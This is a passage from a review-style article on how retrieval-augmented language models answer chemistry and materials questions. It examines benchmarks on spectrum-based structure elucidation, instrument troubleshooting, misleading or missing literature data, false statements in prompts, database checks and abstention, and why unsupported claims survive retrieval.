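The rise between 5 and 15 passages is only four answers out of 30. More relevant evidence may explain it, but the judge also had three times as many passages that could support a claim.

An answer that accurately reports the wrong rows counts as fully supported, because the judge treats the query results as evidence. If the published shares are accurate, 29 of the 30 answers were fully supported with 15 passages, but at most 24 of the queries were fully correct. If both tests used the same queries, at least five fully supported answers relied on a query that was not fully correct.

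The literature search also missed evidence. Vangara and colleagues report that its first five results included 60% of the relevant papers, but their definition of this measure doesn't match their numbers. They describe a list of five relevant papers for each question, so a single result could cover at most 20% of the list, but they report 43% for a single result. Some lists may have been shorter. The first five passages also came from only 2.3 different papers on average, which is a clearer problem. The unsupported statements arose mainly where the search had missed a relevant mechanism. In other cases, the model generalised slightly beyond its evidence.

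Three battery scientists rated ten of the answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged 4.17 for scientific accuracy and 4.37 for grounding in evidence, but only 3.27 for how easy the citations were to interpret. The low citation score matters because a chemist who can't trace a claim to its source can't easily tell whether the claim is wrong. The raters were colleagues of the researchers, which could have made them more generous. The study has no full numerical comparison with other systems, so it doesn't establish how much the literature search improved the answers.

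### Inferring a structure from a spectrum

General models can do very badly when they have to work out a molecule from its spectrum. *SpecX* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave three models lists of peaks and asked for the molecule as a SMILES string. The paper's text gives the best result with proton NMR alone as 0.6%, from DeepSeek-V3, but its results table gives 0.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 reached 1.5% when it was also given carbon NMR and a mass spectrum, which shows the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into.

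A year earlier, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, had reported success rates of up to 94%. The two studies set very different tasks. In this table, heavy atoms are all atoms except hydrogen:

| Study | Models | Heavy atoms | Information supplied | Right structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Three general models | 5 to 35 | Proton NMR | 0 to 0.8% |
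| Xiang and colleagues | Three general models | 5 to 35 | Proton and carbon NMR, mass spectrum | 0 to 1.5% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Specialist model | 5 to 35 | Proton NMR, molecular formula | 51.5% |
| Runcie and colleagues | Non-reasoning models | Up to 10 | Proton and carbon NMR, molecular formula | 20 to 30% |
| Runcie and colleagues | Reasoning models | Up to 10 | Proton and carbon NMR, molecular formula | 73 to 94% |
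| Runcie and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 30 | As above, plus three two-dimensional NMR spectra | 20% (10 of 50) |

The molecular formula makes the problem much easier. For a compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, it gives the total number of rings and double bonds:

rings + double bonds = (2 × carbons + 2 − hydrogens) / 2

Aspirin is C₉H₈O₄, so its rings and double bonds total (18 + 2 − 8) / 2 = 6. The benzene ring accounts for four (one ring and three double bonds), and the two C=O groups account for the rest. The formula also rules out an amide, because it contains no nitrogen. In one of Runcie and colleagues' examples, the reasoning model o3-mini attributed a carbon peak to a carboxylic acid, then dropped this because it conflicted with the formula. Xiang and colleagues withheld the formula from the general models but gave it to the specialist, so the gap between 0.8% and 51.5%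 isn't due to training alone.

Larger molecules are also harder to identify, because the number of possible structures grows rapidly with the number of atoms. Aspirin, with 13 heavy atoms, is larger than every molecule in Runcie and colleagues' easier set. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one structure with 25 heavy atoms. According to the summary of its reasoning, it identified two rings and a propyl chain, then connected them using the two-dimensional spectra, which show which atoms are bonded or close to one another.

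Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on the small molecules also rose from 33% to 94% as Runcie and colleagues let it reason for longer. None of the three general models in *SpecX* is a reasoning model. But this can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because Runcie and colleagues' non-reasoning models, which also included a version of DeepSeek-V3, still solved 20 to 30% of the small molecules.

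#### Choosing a structure or writing one

*SpectrumWorld* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models that accept images. On average, the models chose the right structure from four options 56% of the time, but wrote out the correct molecule from images of its spectra only 3.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% on the first task and 5% on the second. The second task had only 20 questions, so Gemini's 5% is a single correct answer. The averages still leave little doubt that multiple choice is far easier, since a model can eliminate three wrong structures without being able to construct the right one.

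Accuracy can also be misleading when models only have to name functional groups. Given mass spectra, the smallest model in *SpecX*, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, answered "no" for every functional group and had an accuracy of 86.0%. DeepSeek-V3 did name groups and scored lower, at 82.4%. Most molecules lack most of the 37 groups on the list, so a model that names none can score higher than one that names some. The F1 score reverses the order, at 0 for Qwen and 0.286 for DeepSeek-V3. The best F1 from any combination of spectra was 0.408, so even models that did name groups often named absent ones, missed present ones, or both.

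#### Simulated and measured spectra

All the NMR spectra in *SpecX* and in Runcie and colleagues' test were simulated. Xiang and colleagues point out that measured spectra differ because of the solvent, the instrument and the temperature. A real sample may also contain impurities. Success rates could therefore be lower on laboratory spectra than on simulated ones.

Xiang and colleagues also tested the three general models on measured spectra of 432 molecules, and none of the models identified any of the molecules. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the set has only mass spectra and ultraviolet–visible spectra, which contain much less information about structure than NMR does. Even the specialist model, given simulated spectra and the molecular formula, found the right structure only 10.1% of the time from a mass spectrum and 0.7% of the time from an ultraviolet–visible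 spectrum.

#### Newer models

Newer models are better, though the tests are hard to compare. Recent NMR scores in *LabOPBench* were still below 50%. Kamber (2026), in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 with ChemDraw and MestReNova, two programs chemists already use. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its overall claim about the model's usefulness in chemistry as "a modest one" in *Making Claude a chemist*.

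Other researchers have begun using agents for this task. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) treats it as a search, and *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (2026) divides it among several agents. In principle, an agent can propose a structure, predict its spectrum with ordinary chemistry software and compare the prediction with the measurement. Retrieving a passage about the molecule can't provide this check. For example, an agent that proposes aspirin can reject it if the measured spectrum lacks the CH₃ peak.

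*SpecX*, *SpectrumWorld* and Runcie and colleagues' benchmark all tested models without retrieved literature, so they don't measure how much retrieval would help. Retrieval could supply typical peak positions, which would be most useful to a model that doesn't already know them. A collection of reference spectra would probably help more with known compounds, because a close match could identify the molecule. For a new compound, the model would still have to assemble the structure itself.

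### Diagnosing a faulty instrument

Troubleshooting laboratory instruments raises a similar problem. The *TroubleRAG* benchmark tests retrieval systems on 113 scenarios involving instruments such as mass spectrometers and chromatographs. Chromatography separates a mixture into its components, each of which ideally appears as a narrow, symmetrical peak. *TroubleRAG* argues that earlier tests of retrieval in chemistry mostly use short, general questions, while chemists need help with open-ended problems and highly technical documentation.

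Retrieval can help diagnose instrument faults because manuals describe common ones, and it significantly improved the advice in *LLMs as Lab Engineers*. The study graded advice partly on the risk of misinformation, which matters because a fluent but wrong diagnosis could lead someone to replace a working part. But a better risk score doesn't measure how many false or unsupported claims remain.

A manual also can't identify the cause of a fault in a particular instrument. Suppose a chromatography peak develops a long tail. The manual may list a worn column, the wrong acidity and a poorly fitted connection as possible causes. If the model says that the column is worn, the passage doesn't support that claim, because it lists a worn column only as a possibility. Someone has to test the instrument to find the actual cause.

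## Why do unsupported claims survive retrieval?

A model can make an unsupported claim even when it retrieves a relevant passage, for example by naming one fault as the cause when the manual only lists several possibilities. Many errors start earlier, when the search returns the wrong passage or nothing useful. The model could then decline to answer, but models often make up an answer instead.

This table follows the chain from the source to the answer. The last column describes the evidence that each cause leads to wrong or unsupported answers about chemistry or materials:

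| Stage | Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The fact isn't in the searchable text | A paper gives a yield only in a drawing | Plausible but untested |
| Before the answer | Names don't match | The question says "aspirin", the paper "2-acetoxybenzoic acid" | Tested with database lookups |
| Before the answer | A close relative turns up instead | A search for one form of titanium dioxide returns another | Individual cases |
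| Before the answer | The source is wrong, or sources conflict | Two papers give different conductivities for one electrolyte | Tested only with invented statements |
| In the answer | The model joins facts wrongly | One sample's hardness goes to another | Tested directly |
| In the answer | The model drops a condition | It gives a vapour pressure without the temperature | Plausible but untested |
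| In the answer | The model prefers its memory | It answers 135 °C when the passage says 153 °C | One small sample of errors |
| In the answer | The model adds detail | It supplies a formula that no passage contains | A few small tests |

### Facts that the search can't reach

Chemists publish many of their results as drawings. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025) present ChemEAGLE, a system that reads reactions from figures and tables. They tested it on 19 articles with 2,149 reactions in Reaxys, a database that experts compile by hand. Of those reactions, 12% appeared only in the articles' text. Some of the other 88% may also appear in the text, where a search could find them, but a system that indexes only paragraphs would probably miss many.

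The pattern is similar in electrochemistry. In *ElectroChemDB*, the database that *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) describes, 66.2% of the records with a known source draw on at least one table or figure. This includes 58.6% that combine a table or figure with the text and 7.6% that come entirely from a single table or figure. A text search would therefore often find only part of a record, such as an electrolyte's composition but not its conductivity. This may be riskier than finding nothing, because the model receives a relevant passage with information missing. Concrete research has the same problem, as more than 60% of publications don't give compressive strength in a table, most likely because they plot it, according to *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026).

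Reading the figures automatically can introduce new errors. On 424 published graphics, general models that accept images found up to 89% of the reactions but transcribed at most 31% of those exactly. ChemEAGLE, which uses specialist software to supply the structures, found 97% and transcribed 85% exactly. A misread structure is often a valid SMILES string for the wrong molecule, so the record looks normal. ChemEAGLE's confidence score marked 86% of its misread structures as doubtful, compared with 99% of the reactions where it had failed to fill in a placeholder.

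These studies count what software extracts from papers, but they don't measure how often a question-answering system makes a false claim because the fact it needed was in a figure.

### Names that don't match and compounds that are too alike

A database lookup works only if the software recognises the substance's name. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a retriever that looked up each substance in a question as a deployed system would. It found all 141 molecules in PubChem but only 27 of 127 crystals in the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal properties. One reason was that the software needed a formula to search, and it couldn't derive one from many of the crystal names.

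The retriever returned the wrong space group, a label for a crystal's symmetry, for 7 of the 27 crystals it found. For example, it returned anatase's space group for a question about rutile, because it searched by formula and took the form that the database lists as most stable. Rutile and anatase have the same formula, TiO₂, but different arrangements of atoms, so checking the formula wouldn't reveal the mistake.

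Vector retrieval could confuse related compounds in a similar way. *ChemPile* (2025) compared 5,000 pairs of molecules and found a correlation of 0.72 between the similarity of their structures and the similarity of the vectors for their systematic names. In *ReadMOF* (2026), a search based on the names of metal–organic frameworks also returned frameworks with other metals or altered ligands. *ReadMOF* presents this as a strength, and it does help chemists explore related materials, but a chemist looking up the pore size of a particular framework needs results for that framework only.

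Retrieval also depends on wording. *ChEmbed* (2025), which presents an encoder trained on chemistry, tested searches for compounds with a given role and found that the explicit name of the role was important to their success. A description of a drug as blocking a clotting enzyme could therefore rank low if it never uses the word "anticoagulant".

None of these three studies checked the answers a model would write from the retrieved results. The wrong melting point for P(4HB) may well have come from a passage about a closely related material, but one case can't show how often this happens.

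### Sources that are wrong or disagree

Some published values are misleading even when a system finds and copies them correctly. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) examines the ionic conductivity of solid electrolytes, which is how easily ions move through them. A conductivity value can be meaningless if the paper doesn't specify the temperature, the unit or the quantity plotted. Some researchers plot conductivity multiplied by absolute temperature instead of conductivity itself, and confusing the two at 25 °C (298 K) changes the value about 300-fold. A paper on concrete may give a surface area in m²/g when its size suggests m²/kg, a 1,000-fold error. Such errors follow common reporting habits, so comparing several papers won't necessarily expose them.

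Two sources can also disagree when neither contains a mistake. A band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely through a solid, and the Materials Project calculates it with a method that gives values 1 to 2 eV below experimental ones. When Polat and colleagues checked models' answers against this database, the check flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. A system that changed those 107 answers to match the database would have replaced measurements with less accurate calculations.

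Later papers sometimes overturn earlier ones, so a search can retrieve conflicting evidence. *MagTrace* (2026) tracks how the literature revises the magnetic order of materials, the pattern in which their atoms' magnetic moments line up. Citing earlier work, it reports that conflicting evidence often misleads search agents even after they have retrieved everything they need. That work studied general search tasks, and nobody has shown how often this happens with chemistry questions.

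### Joining facts wrongly

ChemComp, the benchmark that Khodadad and colleagues introduced, is the most direct test in chemistry of whether perfect retrieval removes errors. They built its questions in four steps:

1. They took up to 500 words from the introductions of ChemRxiv papers and cut them into short passages.
2. Software found the chemical names, and GPT-4o checked them and extracted relations between them. This produced a network of 14,523 substances and other entities with 13,419 links.
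3. A program followed chains of one to four links, each from a different text.
4. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a question for each link, then merged them into one question that hides the intermediate answers.

One chain runs from solution to graphene, membranes, nitrogen and finally a chromium-based framework. The resulting question is which framework is strongly selective for oxygen over "the major atmospheric diatomic gas". It describes that gas through its connection to membranes, radiation shields and a carbon material. To answer, a model must identify the gas as nitrogen and connect it to the right framework.

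The correct passages raised average accuracy from 34% to 66%, but Khodadad and colleagues didn't test passages from a real search. Averaging their results for 14 model versions by the number of linked facts gives:

| Linked facts | No documents | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 74% |
| 2 | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 33% | 64% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% |

The number of facts affected some models far more than others. With the correct passages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% with one fact to 49% with four, while GPT-5's fell by 7 points. Models that reason before answering averaged 69% with the correct passages, compared with 62% for the others.

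The remaining one-third error rate is specific to these questions, which are phrased as riddles that few chemists would ask. Khodadad and colleagues ran the same comparison on chemistry questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and average accuracy rose from 49% without the passages to 79% with them. One model, Mistral Large, scored only 1% with the passages, presumably because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Without that model, the average with passages is 85%. Even with perfect retrieval, then, about 15% of answers to the HotpotQA questions were wrong, compared with 34% for the riddles.

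When models extract data from papers, they also sometimes assign a property to the wrong material or sample, even with the right text in the prompt. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) analysed 40 errors in extracted material properties. In 25 of them, the model had confused samples or materials, usually by giving one material's property to another. One paper stated that hardness rose from 330 HV in the "solutionized condition" to 380 HV after 50 hours of ageing. The model didn't recognise that the solutionized sample was the starting point, at zero hours, and assigned its hardness to a later stage. Such errors were uncommon in that study, since extraction was mostly accurate.

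### Losing the conditions of a value

An answer that drops a value's conditions can still get a good faithfulness score. If a passage lists water's vapour pressure as 3.2 kPa at 25 °C and the answer gives only "3.2 kPa", a model judge could well count the claim as supported.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) lists temperature, pressure, purity and phase as details that must accompany values such as vapour pressure, density and solubility. It also warns against confusing percentages by moles with percentages by mass. For example, a mixture of water with 10% ethanol by moles contains 22% ethanol by mass, so "10% ethanol" could mean either of two different mixtures.

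The clearest example of a model dropping such details comes from outside chemistry. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a system that answers questions about papers described how researchers had tested a microphone. It named all four types of measurement correctly but left out the frequency, sound pressure and test environment, which were in the source. A chemistry answer could omit a reaction's temperature and solvent in the same way, and the spectroscopy answer omitted even the R² value itself. How often chemistry answers leave out conditions is unknown.

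### When memory and the passage disagree

If a model is given the misprinted data sheet for aspirin but answers from its training data, it gives the correct melting point without support from the passage. If it repeats the data sheet's figure instead, its answer is supported but false.

Studies outside chemistry disagree about whether models follow their memory or a supplied passage when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of these studies. In a 2021 study that changed the names in a passage, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent passages written to contradict what the models knew, they followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7%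 when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

The chemistry evidence that models answer from memory rather than from retrieved passages comes from ChemComp's sample of 50 harder questions. In that sample, 39% of wrong answers didn't appear in the correct passages supplied. A larger test examines cases where models follow a false passage.

#### PHRBENCH: false statements in the prompt

*PHRBENCH* (2026) has 460 questions, of which 120 are about chemistry. Fifty of these come from a dataset on whether compounds enter the brain, 50 from ChemBench and 20 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each chemistry question, GPT-4o wrote one true statement and ten false ones, all relevant to the question. The researchers reviewed the statements by hand, and Gemini 3 Pro then checked them.

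One question is which of four alcohols with the same formula has the highest boiling point. The true statement is that branching reduces a molecule's surface area and can weaken the attraction between molecules. The false statement is that branching strengthens the attraction and raises the boiling point. A model that relied on the false statement would choose t-butyl alcohol, the most branched of the four, instead of the correct answer, butan-1-ol.

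Eighteen models answered each version ten times. In chemistry, their average accuracy was 23.0% with the true statement and 16.5% with a false one, a drop of 6.57 percentage points, or more than a quarter of their correct answers. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 38.3% to 20.9%.

Part of the drop could be because the true statements helped, since the drop isn't measured against a prompt with no added statement. The scores are also oddly low. If the 50 questions about entering the brain are yes-or-no questions, as in the original dataset, guessing on those alone would get about 21% of all 120 questions right. Unreadable answers or strict scoring may account for some of the errors.

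*PHRBENCH* concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable. They also have more correct answers to lose, so the share lost is a fairer measure:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 72 billion parameters) | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 (8 and 235 billion) | 9% | 30% |

By this measure, the larger models lost a clearly greater share of their correct chemistry answers in two of the three families. Larger models were also better at detecting the false statement, however. Across all four subjects in the benchmark, the largest Qwen 3 model explicitly corrected it in 39% of responses, but only 25% of responses both corrected it and reached the right answer. GPT-5.2 corrected it in less than 4%. Its chemistry responses averaged only about 50 tokens, so this result may be weak evidence about a model that reasons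 at length before answering.

The experiment shows that one relevant false sentence can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. It doesn't measure how often retrieval causes this. GPT-4o wrote each false statement to conflict with a particular question, while a real search returns several passages, some of which may contradict the error. If a search returned something equally misleading for one chemistry question in twenty, with the same effect, average accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 points. How often searches of the chemical literature return such passages is unknown.

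### Adding what the passage lacks

Models also tend to accept plausible claims that go beyond the evidence. *FrontierMat* (2026) asks models which findings a materials study reported, with some of the results withheld. On questions with several correct options, 83% of the general-purpose models' errors included at least one option that the study didn't support, and 49% included every correct option plus at least one unsupported one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an average of 3.03 options, while the correct answers averaged 2.33.

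GPT-6 Astra gave all the correct options plus an extra one on 19% of the questions, compared with 35–49% for the other four general-purpose models. But it left out correct options on 30%. In one case, it calculated part of a copper alloy's strength but did not infer the total, which was among the withheld results.

*FrontierMat* suggests that current models still differ widely in how readily they endorse claims that are merely plausible. It doesn't test whether models add claims to an answer when the right passage is available, because they didn't have the full results.

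### Could better systems make the remainder negligible?

There is a good case that stronger models and additional checks could remove most of the errors that survive retrieval. The newest model in ChemComp is GPT-5 and the newest in *PHRBENCH* is GPT-5.2, both well behind the current best, and neither study let models search again or consult a database. The effects of safeguards can also multiply. If 10% of answers contain an error, and a stronger model, a second search and a database check each remove half of the remaining errors, the error rate falls to 10% × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.25%.

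This calculation assumes that each safeguard works as well on errors the others missed as it does on errors in general. If a fact exists only in an unread figure, a stronger model may lack it, a second search won't find it and the database may not contain it. Whether the remaining errors are negligible therefore depends on how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

#### Structured databases

Polat and colleagues provide the best test of this with newer models. They gave 528 questions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. These are the pooled results without retrieval and with the live database lookup described above. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and the error rates count only answers that gave a readable value:

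| Question | Error without retrieval | Error with lookup | No readable answer with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 5.3% | 59.4% |

For molecular formulas, retrieval left a negligible error rate of 0.2%. PubChem supplied both the retrieved formulas and the reference answers, so the models copied the formulas almost perfectly, but this comparison can't detect mistakes in PubChem itself. Stronger models also needed retrieval less. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of formulas wrong from memory, compared with 46% for Qwen3-235B.

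The lookup hardly changed the error rates for crystals because it found only about a fifth of the crystals. When the researchers instead supplied the correct formation energy and told the models to restate it, only 1% of answers were wrong or unreadable. Nearly all the errors on this task were therefore retrieval failures. On ChemComp, by contrast, models made many errors despite perfect retrieval. The obvious difference is that ChemComp requires them to work out which facts belong together rather than copy a number.

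The main proposal of Polat and colleagues is to let the model answer first, check its claims against databases, and retrieve a value only when a check fails. The error rate afterwards is

new error rate = e(1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

where e is the original error rate, d the share of errors the check detects, and r the share of detected errors the model then repairs. The last term covers correct answers that the check wrongly flags (f) and the model then spoils (b). For formulas, the first term gives 22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. For formation energies, the check detected only 19% of the errors, and the rate fell from 31% to 24%. The models repaired 80–97% of detected errors on every task, so undetected errors make up most of the remainder.

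Correcting a fact also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without checks and 80% when software checked only the underlying facts. It rose to 90% when the software also checked the calculated result. Almost all of that gain came from Qwen3-235B.

Combining literature retrieval with chemical checks also helped with planning syntheses. *SureRoute* (2026) reports flaws in 4.6% of its first-choice routes, compared with 18.9–27.4% for leading language models. Chemists at the company XtalPi looked for implausible mechanisms and functional groups that would interfere with a reaction. Because *SureRoute* both adds routes from the literature and demotes routes that fail its checks, the result doesn't separate the effects of retrieval and checking.

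#### Repeated search and tools

The evidence for agents is weaker. Chen and colleagues gave two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, all of ChemEAGLE's tools for reading reactions. The better agent reached an F1 score of 47.7%, while ChemEAGLE scored about 78% and 80% with the same two underlying models. The agents had written or edited between 71% and 79% of their wrong molecules themselves instead of copying them from a tool.

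This test covered reading figures rather than searching for answers, but the same risk applies when an agent retrieves a correct SMILES string and retypes it. The test also supports part of the optimistic case, since better design reduced the errors far more than access to the tools alone did. ChemEAGLE largely avoids the problem by having the model refer to molecules by number while ordinary software copies the structures.

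#### Abstention

A system can also flag doubtful cases for a person to check. When chemists checked only the 35% of reactions that ChemEAGLE scored as doubtful, accuracy reached 96.6%, compared with 99.4% when they checked everything, and the work took less than half the time. On whole articles, however, about 9% of the records that ChemEAGLE marked as high-confidence disagreed with Reaxys, so trusting them all would still let some errors through.

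Developers can also train a model to abstain. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) sort questions by whether the model can already answer them and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. When neither is true, they train the model to abstain, penalising even correct guesses. They report a better balance between answering and abstaining than earlier methods, but they tested general questions, not chemistry.

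One method trains the model to answer from memory when it knows the answer but the retrieved passages lack it. A model trained this way should give aspirin's formula even when no passage mentions it. That helps someone who only wants the right formula, but the method deliberately allows claims that the passages don't support.
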